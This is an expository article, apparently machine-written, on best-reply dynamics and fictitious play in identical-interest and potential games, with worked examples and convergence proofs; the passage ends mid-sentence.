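# Best-reply dynamics and fictitious play in games with shared payoffs

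## The coordination problem and the two learning rules

Best-reply dynamics and fictitious play are two rules for choosing an action in a game that the same players repeat many times. Under best-reply dynamics, a player picks the action that does best against the others' most recent actions. Under fictitious play, a player uses the share of past rounds in which the others played each action as a forecast, and picks the action that does best against that forecast. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists study both rules, often in games where the players want the same outcome but cannot talk, so they can coordinate only through their actions.

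Players with a shared payoff have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two people have agreed to meet but forgot to say whether at the station or at the library. Neither cares which, as long as both go to the same place. Each should go to the station if they expect the other to go there, and the same is true of the library. So each has to guess which place the other expects.

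If the library is the nicer place, and both know that both think so, they may well choose it by reasoning. They can't do this when the places are equally good, or when each person knows only her own payoffs and cannot tell that the other shares them. It is also impractical in big games, because ten players with ten actions each have ten billion combinations to search for the best one.

Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) point out in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that players find it hard to coordinate by introspection when a game has several equilibria (self-consistent outcomes, defined below). People often miss an equilibrium on the first try even when there is only one. In a classroom game they describe, students pick numbers from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everybody to choose 0, yet the average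 is around 30, and a student who reasoned all the way to 0 loses. When the students repeat the game and see the results, their numbers fall towards 0. The two learning rules are simple models of how repetition with feedback moves players towards an equilibrium they did not reach by reasoning alone.

### Games, best replies and equilibria

A finite game has players $1,\dots,n$. Each player $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from a finite set without seeing the others' choices, and then receives a payoff $u_i(a_i,a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ denotes the others' actions. Players may also randomise, in which case we use their expected payoffs. A best reply is an action that maximises a player's payoff given what the player expects the others to do.

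A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is pure if nobody randomises and mixed otherwise. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) breaks the idea into two conditions: each player best-replies to a belief about the others, and the beliefs are correct. The second condition makes coordination hard. A player can calculate a best reply to a given belief, but when a game has several equilibria, the payoffs alone do not determine which beliefs will be correct.

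In an identical-interest game, every player receives the same payoff from each combination of actions, so $u_1=\dots=u_n=u$. A pure equilibrium is a combination that no single player can improve by changing their own action. The combination with the highest $u$ is therefore always a pure equilibrium. There may also be pure equilibria with lower $u$, which two players might improve considerably by changing their actions together.

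Potential games are a wider class. A potential game has one function $\Phi$, the potential, whose change equals the gain of any single player $i$ who switches from an action $x$ to another action $y$:

$$\Phi(y,a_{-i})-\Phi(x,a_{-i})=u_i(y,a_{-i})-u_i(x,a_{-i}).$$

Every identical-interest game is a potential game, with the shared payoff as its potential, but players in a potential game can also have different payoffs. For example, suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers event A and the second prefers event B. Meeting at A pays them 2 and 1, meeting at B pays them 1 and 2, and missing each other pays both nothing. A potential for this game is 2 when they meet at either event, 1 when each goes alone to their own favourite, and 0 when each goes alone to the other's. When one of them switches events, that person's payoff and the potential change by the same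 amount, so any switch that benefits the person making it also raises the potential.

The couple's game is also a coordination game, which means that matching actions are strict equilibria, so a player who deviates alone from a match gets a lower payoff. Miscoordination occurs when the players' actions don't match and they lose a payoff they could have shared.

Terms vary between literatures. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, use "identical interests" more broadly, for any game with the same best replies as a game with identical payoffs. Doubling one player's payoffs, for example, doesn't change any best replies. Computer scientists often call games with identical payoffs cooperative; Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, call them "common-payoff" or "team" games.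 In economics, however, cooperative game theory is the study of coalitions and binding agreements. Lambert, Epelman and Smith (2003), in *A Fictitious Play Approach to Large-Scale Optimization*, can therefore describe a game with identical payoffs as non-cooperative, because the players choose separately and without binding agreements. With the two learning rules, "cooperative" means only that the players share payoffs.

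### The rules as formulas

Under best-reply dynamics, a player who revises after round $t$ chooses

$$a_i^{t+1}\in\arg\max_{a_i}\;u_i(a_i,a_{-i}^{t}).$$

Karelas (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, calls best-reply dynamics arguably the most natural way to play a game repeatedly. There are two versions. In one-at-a-time best reply, a single player revises at each step while the others repeat their previous actions. In simultaneous best reply, all players revise at once, each best-replying to the previous round. The one-at-a-time version needs a rule for whose turn it is. The simultaneous version does not, which Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) count as an advantage in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*. If all players in the simultaneous version choose the same actions two rounds in a row, each is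 best-replying to the others, so they have found a pure equilibrium.

Under fictitious play, each player keeps the empirical frequencies of the others' actions, that is, the share of past rounds in which each action was played. After $t$ rounds the frequency of action $a$ for player $j$ is

$$f_j^{t}(a)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{r=1}^{t}\mathbf 1[a_j^{r}=a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if player $j$ took action $a$ in round $r$ and 0 if not. Player $i$ then best-replies to these frequencies as though they were the others' randomised strategies:

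$$a_i^{t+1}\in\arg\max_{a_i}\;u_i(a_i,f_{-i}^{t}).$$

The opening move is arbitrary. As usually stated, all players do this simultaneously.

In fictitious play, a player has to store only the current frequencies and the number of rounds. After each round, the player can update the old frequencies by $f^{t+1}=f^{t}+\frac{1}{t+1}(a^{t+1}-f^{t})$, where $a^{t+1}$ puts all its weight on the action just played. Beliefs change more slowly as the step size $1/(t+1)$ shrinks. The second round moves a belief half of the way towards the latest action, and the hundredth moves it one hundredth of the way. Computing a best reply may be more demanding than storing the frequencies, because, as Lambert and colleagues point out, an exact best reply can, at worst, require evaluating the payoff of every combination of actions in the game.

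Under both rules, players must know their own payoffs and see what the others did. They need not know the others' payoffs or plans, or even that everybody's payoffs are the same. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues call simultaneous best reply "uncoupled" for this reason, and the term also applies to fictitious play.

The players' beliefs, however, are usually wrong. A best-replier acts as if the others will repeat their last action. A fictitious player acts as if they draw their actions from a fixed distribution, which Ozdaglar and colleagues call an erroneous assumption because the others are adapting too. Neither kind of player considers that today's action will change what the others do tomorrow, so they constantly teach each other without meaning to. Shoham and colleagues argue that learning cannot be separated from teaching when there are several learners.

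Best-reply dynamics goes back to Augustin Cournot's 1838 book, and the encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* lists it as the earliest example of players optimising against a forecast. George Brown introduced fictitious play around 1950 as a method for solving games on paper (hence "fictitious"). Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the players updated alternately in Brown's original version.

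### One family of recall weights

The two rules differ in recall, which is how much of the past a player uses, and a single number can express the difference. Let a round of age $s$ count with weight $g^s$, where the latest round has age 0. The belief that player $j$ will take action $a$ next is then

$$b_j^{t+1}(a)=\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}g^{s}\,\mathbf 1[a_j^{t-s}=a]}{\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}g^{s}}.$$

When $g=1$, every round counts equally and the formula gives fictitious play. When $g=0$, only the latest round counts (taking $0^0$ as 1) and the formula gives simultaneous best reply. For values in between, older rounds count less. At $g=0.5$, the latest round has weight 1, the one before it 0.5, and the one before that 0.25, so the latest round always has at least half of the total weight. *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002) uses this formula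 to describe beliefs in laboratory games, and experimenters have estimated $g$ from people's choices.

*Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* treats another way to shorten memory, a variant with bounded recall in which players count only a fixed number of recent rounds. Timing matters separately from recall, since one-at-a-time and simultaneous best reply have the same short memory but can behave very differently.

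### A game worked by hand

Two players each choose A or B. Each receives 2 if they match on A, 1 if they match on B, and 0 otherwise.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0 | 1 |

The game has two pure equilibria, (A,A) and (B,B). A player who believes that the other will choose A with probability $p$ expects $2p$ from A and $1-p$ from B, so A is the better choice whenever $p$ is above 1/3. In the mixed equilibrium, both players choose A with probability 1/3, and neither can gain by changing. Each player's expected payoff is then 2/3, less than they would get by matching on either action.

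Now start the players at (A,B), with player 1 on A and player 2 on B.

| Round | One-at-a-time best reply, player 2 revising first | Simultaneous best reply | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A,B), pays 0 | (A,B), pays 0 | (A,B), pays 0 |
| 2 | (A,A), pays 2 | (B,A), pays 0 | (B,A), pays 0 |
| 3 | (A,A), pays 2 | (A,B), pays 0 | (A,A), pays 2 |
| 4 | (A,A), pays 2 | (B,A), pays 0 | (A,A), pays 2 |

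When player 1 is on A and player 2 is on B, one-at-a-time best reply leads them to coordinate after a single move. They match on A if player 2 moves first. If player 1 moves first, they match on B and stay there, with a payoff of 1.

Two players who start mismatched and best-reply simultaneously never match. Each switches to the action the other has just left, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction, and they earn 0 forever. They would have matched in round 2 if only one of them had switched, but a player who expects the other to stay put has no reason to wait. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that the same thing happens in any two-player potential game without ties when simultaneous best reply does not settle. Play ends up alternating between two action combinations, and pairing player 1's action from either one with player 2's action from the other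 gives an equilibrium.

Players using fictitious play make the same mistake in round 2, because after one round the average of the past is just the last round. After round 2, each has seen the other play A once and B once, so each puts probability 1/2 on A. This is above 1/3, so both choose A in round 3. The frequency of A then keeps rising, so they play (A,A) in every later round.

The players can coordinate in this game without full recall. After round 2, player 2 has seen player 1 play A and then B, and with recall weight $g$ assigns probability $g/(1+g)$ to A. This exceeds 1/3 exactly when $g$ is above 1/2. Player 1 saw the actions in the opposite order and chooses A for any $g$. The players therefore coordinate in round 3 if $g$ is above 1/2. If $g$ is below 1/2, player 2 goes back to B and the players keep swapping actions forever.

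If the match on A pays $r$ instead of 2, with $r$ greater than 1, the dividing line lies at $g=1/r$. The closer the two matches are in value, the longer the memory players need to break the cycle. When both matches pay 1, even players using fictitious play are indifferent after round 2, and what happens next depends on their tie-breaking rule, which is how they choose among several best replies.

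### Why study rules this simple

Shoham and colleagues complain that researchers who study learning in groups often leave their aims unstated and mix them, which makes their results hard to compare. Work on these two rules has at least three aims, and each requires different evidence.

One purpose of studying learning rules is to explain where equilibrium comes from. In the traditional account, players reason their way to it because they are fully rational and know that the others are too. Fudenberg and Levine (1998), in *The Theory of Learning in Games*, develop an alternative in which equilibrium emerges in the long run as less than fully rational people search for better choices. For this purpose, it matters whether people behave at all as the rules describe.

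The learning rules are also useful for computation. Lambert and colleagues take a large optimisation problem, assign each variable to a separate player, and give all the players the value of the overall objective as their shared payoff. The players can then work out their best replies in parallel, and any pure equilibrium they reach is a solution that no change to a single variable can improve. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work on routing traffic through a large road network, in which a simplified fictitious play reduced the computing needed without producing worse routes. For this purpose, the method needs to run fast and give good answers, but it doesn't need to describe how drivers think.

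The two rules also serve as a baseline for other learning algorithms. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) describes fictitious play as probably the earliest learning algorithm for repeated two-player games and the foundation of several later ones, but warns that it is prone to miscoordination when it plays against a copy of itself. A more elaborate program that learns to coordinate should at least do so better than fictitious play.

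## Proofs that best-reply dynamics reaches an equilibrium

When players with identical payoffs take turns to best-reply in a finite game, they always reach a pure equilibrium, provided that a player who is already best-replying does not switch and that every player keeps getting turns. Each switch raises the payoff of the player who makes it, and therefore everyone's payoff. The players can never return to a combination of actions they have left, because its payoff is lower than their current one. There are finitely many combinations, so the switching must eventually stop. Since every player keeps getting turns, it stops only when no player can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a pure equilibrium.

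The first assumption matters when actions tie. If every combination of actions gives the same payoff, players who switch between equally good actions can keep switching forever. The players don't need to pick the best switch available, however. The proof uses only the fact that the shared payoff goes up, so it also works for better replies, which are any switches that raise a player's own payoff.

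### Potential games

*Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) gives the same proof for potential games, with the potential $\Phi$ in place of the shared payoff. Every switch that benefits the player making it raises $\Phi$, so no combination of actions can recur.

In another paper from 1996, *Potential Games*, Monderer and Shapley called this the finite improvement property, meaning that every sequence of improving switches by single players ends, whatever order they move in. Berger cites their proof that, conversely, a two-player game without ties has an ordinal potential if every such sequence ends. An ordinal potential is a function that rises whenever a player gains by switching, though not necessarily by the amount the player gains. In *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, Milchtaich shows how to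 build one by scoring each combination as minus the length of the longest sequence of improving switches that starts from it. An equilibrium scores 0, and every improving switch raises the score because the longest sequence that can follow is shorter.

A rising potential does not have to make anybody better off when the players' payoffs differ. Marden and colleagues give this example, in which player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column:

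| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The potential is 0 at (U,L), 2 at (D,R) and 1 at the other two combinations. From (U,L), player 1 gains 1 by moving to D, and then player 2 gains 1 by moving to R. The potential has risen from 0 to 2, but both players are back to a payoff of 0, because each one's gain was the other's loss. In an identical-interest game, the potential is the payoff itself, so it can't rise unless the players' payoffs rise too.

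### Weakly acyclic games

A game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination of strategies, at least one sequence of improving single-player switches leads to a pure equilibrium. Other sequences may cycle. According to Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Young (1993) introduced this idea to the study of dynamics in games in *The Evolution of Conventions*. Every potential game is weakly acyclic because every sequence of improving switches in such a game ends at an equilibrium.

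*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) describes three routers that send traffic to the same destination. Router 1 can send its traffic directly or through router 3, router 2 directly or through router 1, and router 3 directly or through router 2. Each router most prefers a route through both of the others, then the direct link, then a route through only one. The only pure equilibrium is for all three to send directly.

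Suppose routers 1 and 2 send directly and router 3 sends through router 2. Router 1 can get its favourite route by sending through router 3. If it does, router 3 best-replies by going direct, then router 2 by sending through router 1, router 1 by going direct, router 3 by sending through router 2, and router 2 by going direct. After these six best replies they are back where they started, and they can repeat the cycle forever. But if router 3 had moved first, it would have gone direct, and that one switch would have brought all three to the equilibrium. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that the network settles with probability one as long as each router always has some chance of being the next to move.

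Milchtaich describes weak acyclicity with a different score, which is the smallest number of improving switches needed to reach an equilibrium, multiplied by −1. In a weakly acyclic game, some improving switch always raises this score, but others may lower it. Allowing only switches that raise the score would therefore prevent cycles.

For best-reply dynamics, the path to equilibrium has to consist of best replies, and a path of better replies may not be enough. Marden and colleagues give a game that illustrates the difference, shown here with its actions relabelled:

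| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

At (B,C), only player 1 wants to move, and player 1's best reply is C. Player 2 then switches to B, player 1 switches to B, and player 2 switches back to C, which returns them to (B,C). Only one player wants to move at each of these four combinations, so players who always choose best replies never leave this cycle, whatever the order of turns. They would escape if player 1 settled for a payoff of 0.1 by moving from (B,C) to (A,C), because player 2 would then choose A and both would get 1.

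Other games have a pure equilibrium that players can't reach from some starting points, even if they may switch to any better reply and not just a best one. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two players get 9 each if both choose their first action. Each also has two other actions. When both players use those, one gets 2 if they match and 1 if they don't, and the other gets the reverse. All other combinations pay 0. Players who start with those other actions keep switching between them forever, because a player who switches to the first action alone gets 0. They could reach the equilibrium if a dissatisfied player were willing to try any action, including one that pays less.

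No simple change to the rule would cover every game. Johnston and colleagues cite a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that, with four or more players, any fixed rule based only on a player's own payoffs and the last round's actions will fail to reach a pure equilibrium from some starting point in some game that has one. Such games are rare among randomly drawn games with many players. Checking whether a game is weakly acyclic is unnecessary when players have identical payoffs, but Fabrikant and colleagues cite a proof that the check is intractable in the worst case, even for games with a compact description.

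### The equilibrium can be much worse than the best outcome

The proof for identical-interest games guarantees only a local maximum of the shared payoff, a combination that no single switch improves. It may be far below the global maximum, the highest payoff in the whole game. Suppose both players receive the amounts in this table, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
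| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | $\varepsilon$ |

If both players play B, each gets $\varepsilon$ and would get 0 by switching alone, so neither switches. If both played A, they would get $1/\varepsilon$ times as much, and this ratio grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. So best-reply dynamics cannot guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the best payoff, even in a game with two players and two actions.

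The bad outcome is also common. Suppose the players start at one of the four combinations at random, and a coin decides who moves first. A quarter of the time they start on (B,B) and stay there. Half of the time they start mismatched, and the first to move joins the other player, who is equally likely to be on A or B. They therefore end up on (B,B) half of the time, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. A player on A whose partner is on B compares the 0 from staying with the $\varepsilon$ from switching, and ignores the 1 that both would get on (A,A).

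To get from (B,B) to (A,A), the players must either switch together or pass through a combination with a payoff of 0, which can happen if one of them makes a random mistake. Marden and colleagues propose a different rule for identical-interest games. Under this rule, players occasionally experiment and return to the actions that have given the highest payoff so far. In the long run, they can spend nearly all their time at the best outcome.

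### Somebody has to decide whose turn it is

The players in these proofs cannot communicate, yet they know whose turn it is to move. They would have to agree on the order of turns, and if they could do that, they could perhaps have agreed on an action instead. The proof depends on players taking turns because when two switch at once, each has wrongly assumed that the other would stay put, and the shared payoff may not rise. Berger notes that when two mismatched players swap actions, no sequence of improving single switches leads from the old mismatch to the new one.

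The order of moves can also decide who does better. Suppose the couple from earlier, who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, have each gone alone to their own favourite. Whoever moves first joins the other and gets 1, while the one who stayed gets 2. Both therefore want someone to move, but each would prefer the other to do it.

The players don't need to revise in a fixed order. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, describes turn-taking by the probability that each possible group of players revises in a given round. In games where best replies can lead to an equilibrium from any starting point, the players will reach one if each has some chance of revising alone. A long enough run of single-player moves takes them to an equilibrium, and such a run will eventually happen.

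### Inertia replaces the turns

Players with inertia can create those chances without a schedule. In each round, each player independently repeats their previous action with a fixed probability $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and otherwise best-replies to the others' previous actions.

Suppose two players are mismatched in the game with payoffs 1 and $\varepsilon$, and $\rho=1/2$. Each of them now switches with probability 1/2. There are four equally likely cases:

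| Player 1 | Player 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| stays | stays | still mismatched |
| switches | stays | matched |
| stays | switches | matched |
| switches | switches | mismatched the other way round |

Without inertia the players would swap actions forever, but with it they match with probability 1/2 in each round, so the expected wait is $1/(1/2)=2$ rounds. The chance that they are still mismatched after ten rounds is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand.

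For other values of $\rho$, exactly one player switches with probability $2\rho(1-\rho)$, and the expected wait is

$$\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

The expected time to match is shortest at $\rho=1/2$. It rises to about 5.6 rounds at $\rho=0.9$, because the players usually both stay, and at $\rho=0.1$, because they usually both switch. The players must randomize independently. If they used the same coin flip, they would always both stay or both switch, and would never match.

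Inertia gets the players to match, but it doesn't help them match on the better action. When both have the same $\rho$, a mismatched pair is equally likely to end on A or on B. If one player has more inertia, the other is more likely to be the one who switches. In the couple's game, suppose each has gone to their own favourite, and the first has inertia 0.9 and the second 0.5. Let $p$ be the chance that they end up at the first one's favourite. In each round, the second moves alone with probability $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, the first moves alone with probability $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, and neither moves with probability $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. Both switch with probability $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, which puts each at the other's favourite, and their chance of ending up at the first one's favourite is then $1-p$. So $p=0.45+0.45p+0.05(1-p)$, which gives $p=5/6$.

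Swenson, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed Inertial Best-Response Dynamics*, prove a general result for any number of players. They assume that a path of best replies leads from every combination to a pure equilibrium, and that all pure equilibria are strict, which is true for almost all choices of payoffs. For players who remember only the last round and have no tied best replies, the proof goes as follows. With $n$ players, the chance that one particular player revises while all the others stay is

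$$q=\rho^{\,n-1}(1-\rho).$$

If the players can reach an equilibrium from anywhere in at most $L$ switches, then in any $L$ rounds they follow such a path with probability at least $q^L$. Once they reach a strict equilibrium they stay there, because each player's only best reply is the action they are already playing. The probability that they have not reached one after $k$ blocks of $L$ rounds is therefore at most $(1-q^L)^k$, which goes to 0 as $k$ grows. So the players reach a pure equilibrium with probability one, in at most $L/q^L$ rounds on average.

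This bound is often much too high. In the game with two actions, it gives 4 rounds instead of 2 because it counts only one of the two players who could make the move. With ten players and $\rho=1/2$, a particular player moves alone only once in 1,024 rounds on average. Raising $\rho$ to 0.9 makes that about once in 26. The wait can still be very long in large groups. Arieli and Young show in *Stochastic Learning Dynamics and Speed of Evolution in Population Games* that, under a related rule, the wait can grow exponentially with the size of the population.

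Swenson and colleagues' result also covers players with longer memories, provided they best-reply to a combination once they have seen it enough times in a row. This includes a form of fictitious play with inertia in which old rounds gradually lose weight. When the players reach a new combination, they may have to repeat it for several rounds before they best-reply to it, and inertia gives them a positive chance of repeating it that often. If all rounds count equally, the number of repeats needed can grow with the length of the history, so the same argument doesn't work. Swenson and colleagues think the result may still hold in that case, but they do not prove it.

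## Proofs that fictitious play converges, and what converges

Players using fictitious play all revise at once, so the proof for one-at-a-time best reply doesn't cover them. Monderer and Shapley used a different proof to show that in every identical-interest game, with any number of players, the empirical frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria. The same is true of potential games. Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, note that convergence occurs for any opening moves and any tie-breaking rule, but show that it can take exponentially long.

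In other games, tied payoffs can affect convergence. The frequencies always approach an equilibrium in two-player games with two actions each and no ties, but Monderer and Sela mention a game of the same size with ties in which the frequencies may never do so.

The theorem concerns the players' beliefs, because Ozdaglar and colleagues say that fictitious play converges if those beliefs approach an equilibrium. This definition does not specify what the players do or earn. In one simple game, described below, the beliefs converge while the players earn nothing.

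### Why the gains must fade

Let $f^t$ stand for all the players' frequencies after $t$ rounds. Let $U(f)$ be the expected shared payoff if each player independently drew an action with these frequencies as probabilities. Player $i$'s possible gain is

$$g_i(f)=\max_{a_i}U(a_i,f_{-i})-U(f).$$

The gain is never negative, and the frequencies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's gain is 0.

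In the next round, each player's frequencies move a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards that player's current best reply. If only player $i$'s frequencies moved, $U$ would rise by exactly $g_i(f^t)/(t+1)$, because $U$ is linear in each player's own frequencies. Since they all move together, there are also cross terms, but each of these contains the step size at least twice. So

$$U(f^{t+1})-U(f^t)=\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_i g_i(f^t)+e_t,\qquad |e_t|\le\frac{C}{(t+1)^2},$$

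where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game.

The error $e_t$ arises because each player wrongly assumes that the others won't change their strategies. In fictitious play, the loss from this mistake shrinks with the square of the step size, while the gain from playing best replies shrinks only in proportion to the step size.

The game from the first section, which pays 2 for a match on A and 1 for a match on B, illustrates both terms. The players start at (A,B), where $U=0$. Player 1 could gain 1 by moving to B, and player 2 could gain 2 by moving to A. The step size is 1/2, so the first term is 1.5. But both players move, which makes the error −0.75, so $U$ rises only to 0.75. In round 3, each could gain 0.25 and the step size is 1/3, so the first term is 1/6. The error is +1/12 because both players move to A, and $U$ rises to 1.

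Now add up the changes over all rounds. The total rise in $U$ can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. The errors have a finite sum, because $\sum 1/t^2$ is finite. Therefore

$$\sum_{t}\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_i g_i(f^t)<\infty.$$

But $\sum 1/t$ is infinite, so the players' total gain cannot stay above any fixed positive number forever. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives this argument for potential games, with the expected potential in place of $U$. It also shows that the argument works approximately when the players' gains differ slightly from the changes in a potential. With $n$ players and a difference of at most $\delta$ for any switch, the potential rises in late rounds whenever some player could gain more than $n\delta$.

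The finite sum shows only that the gains fade on average, so the proof must also rule out large gains in rarer and rarer rounds. Castiglione and Arslan (2025) spell out this step in *Fictitious Play in Extensive-Form Games of Imperfect Information*. Suppose the total gain exceeds $2\varepsilon$ after round $t$. The frequencies move by at most a constant times $1/t$ per round, so the total gain takes at least $\kappa t$ more rounds to fall to $\varepsilon$, where $\kappa$ is a positive number that does not depend on $t$. Those rounds add roughly $\varepsilon\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ or more to the sum. If the total gain exceeded $2\varepsilon$ infinitely often, the sum would be infinite. So the total gain goes to 0, and the frequencies approach the set of equilibria.

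For almost every choice of payoffs, the game has finitely many equilibria, and the frequencies converge to one of them. They cannot keep moving between two equilibria, because they would have to keep crossing the region in between, where the gains are not small.

### The equilibrium may still be a bad one

If both players in a two-player game play a strict equilibrium in some round, they repeat it forever, because each observation makes the same reply look better. So in the game that pays 1 for a match on A and a tiny $\varepsilon$ for a match on B, players who start with (B,B) never leave it.

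In this game, fictitious play does better than one-at-a-time best reply when the players start mismatched. Fictitious players swap actions once and then match on A, as in the game worked by hand. If the opening combination is random, they therefore end up on B a quarter of the time, while players who best-reply one at a time end up there half the time.

Players can also get stuck because they never test a belief. Castiglione and Arslan extend the theorem to games in which players move in sequence and see only the moves actually made. They prove convergence provided the possible gain at a decision point doesn't grow in rounds that bypass it. This condition holds in every game where players can see all the earlier moves. Suppose player 1 can stop, which pays each player 1, or let player 2 choose between 2 for each and 0 for each. If player 1 initially believes that player 2 would choose 0,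 player 1 stops every time. Player 2 then never moves, so player 1 never learns otherwise, and both get 1 in every round. This is a Nash equilibrium, as the theorem requires, even though both players could get 2.

### Brown's alternating version

Berger gives a much shorter proof for the version of fictitious play that George Brown originally described. Player 1 moves first, player 2 best-replies to player 1's frequencies, including the action player 1 has just taken, then player 1 best-replies to player 2's updated frequencies, and so on. The proof is for two-player games that have an ordinal potential and no ties.

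Suppose player 1 switches from action $i$ to action $k$ just after player 2 has played $j$. Let $D(y)$ be how much better $k$ is than $i$ for player 1 when player 2's frequencies are $y$. Before player 2 played $j$, action $i$ was a best reply, so $D(y^{t-1})\le 0$. Now $k$ is a best reply, so $D(y^{t})\ge 0$. The new frequencies are a weighted average of the old ones and $j$, which gives

$$D(y^{t})=\frac{t-1}{t}\,D(y^{t-1})+\frac{1}{t}\,D(j).$$

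This is possible only if $D(j)\ge 0$, and since there are no ties, $D(j)>0$. Only the latest observation could have changed player 1's choice, so the new action must do better against that observation. Berger credits this principle to Monderer and Sela.

So when player 1 switches from $i$ to $k$, the move from $(i,j)$ to $(k,j)$ is an improving switch. Player 2 sees $k$ before replying. If player 2 then switches from $j$ to $l$, the same reasoning shows that $l$ does better than $j$ against $k$. The players therefore follow a path of improving single switches, even though each is replying to the average of the other's past play. The ordinal potential rules out cycles, so they eventually stop switching at a pure equilibrium.

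This conclusion is stronger than Monderer and Shapley's because actions settle as well as beliefs. It also applies to more two-player games. Berger points out that ordinal potential games are a substantial share of all two-player games, whereas a randomly drawn game almost never has a potential in the strict sense.

In the game with matches worth 2 and 1, players who alternate match immediately, because player 2 copies player 1's opening move. If that move is B, they stay on B. Alternating fictitious play also has the same drawback as one-at-a-time best reply, because the players need to know who goes first.

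The proof breaks down when both players switch in the same round. Then $k$ does better than $i$ against $j$, and $l$ does better than $j$ against $i$, but the players are now at $(k,l)$, and neither comparison determines whether $l$ is better than $j$ against $k$. The argument still works if the players eventually stop switching in the same round. The difficulty is ruling out simultaneous switches that keep recurring forever. Berger conjectured that simultaneous fictitious play converges in almost all ordinal potential games, but had neither a proof nor a counterexample, and in 2007 called the question open.

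### Correct beliefs and no matches

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Each starts with a belief that counts as much as one observed round. Player 1 thinks player 2 will choose A with probability 0.7, and player 2 thinks player 1 will choose A with probability 0.3. Each chooses A if the belief is above 1/2 and B if it is below.

| Round | Player 1's belief that player 2 chooses A | Player 2's belief that player 1 chooses A | Actions | Payoff |
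|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | (A,B) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (B,A) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | (A,B) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | (B,A) | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | (A,B) | 0 |

The pattern continues forever, so the players never match, even though both beliefs approach the mixed equilibrium of 1/2, consistent with Monderer and Shapley's theorem. Sela and Herreiner, in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, attribute this kind of example to Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps, who published it in 1993. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Fudenberg and Kreps mainly wanted to find a notion of convergence to equilibrium that excludes such failures.

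This is consistent with the theorem because $U(f)$ is what the players would earn if they drew their actions independently, not what they actually earn. Here $U(f)$ approaches 1/2, but the players' actions are perfectly correlated: they always choose opposite actions, which gives them the lowest possible payoff in every round. Neither notices this pattern because each keeps track of how often the other chooses A but not when. Either player could get 1/2 on average by tossing a coin in every round.

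The example doesn't depend on the numbers 0.7 and 0.3. In this game, any opening beliefs that make the players mismatch in round 1 keep them mismatched forever, unless a belief is exactly 1/2, 0 or 1. If all pairs of opening beliefs are equally likely, the players mismatch forever half the time.

Breaking ties at random can lead the players to coordinate. If they have no opening beliefs and start at (A,B), both are indifferent after round 2. If each then tosses a fair coin, they match with probability 1/2 and stay matched. Otherwise they swap actions in the next round, after which they are indifferent again and can toss again. This repeats every two rounds until they match, so they eventually match with probability one.

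### When fictitious players are sure to match

Sela and Herreiner prove that this kind of failure is exceptional. They study two-by-two pure coordination games, where both players get 0 if they don't match, and assume that an indifferent player chooses each best reply with positive probability. In almost every such game, fictitious players match from some round on with probability one, whatever their initial beliefs.

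Suppose, for contradiction, that the players never match. Then player 1 chooses A exactly when player 2 chooses B, so player 1's frequency of A equals player 2's frequency of B. The frequencies must approach an equilibrium, and it can't be a pure one, because the pure equilibria in this game are matches. So they approach the mixed equilibrium, where player 1's probability of A would have to equal player 2's probability of B. But in almost every game these probabilities differ, so the players must match at some point, and after that they keep matching. If ties occur infinitely often, random tie-breaking eventually makes the players match.

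With identical payoffs, it is easy to find the exceptions. Let a match on A pay $x$ and a match on B pay $y$. A player is indifferent when the other's probability $p$ of choosing A satisfies $px=(1-p)y$. So in the mixed equilibrium,

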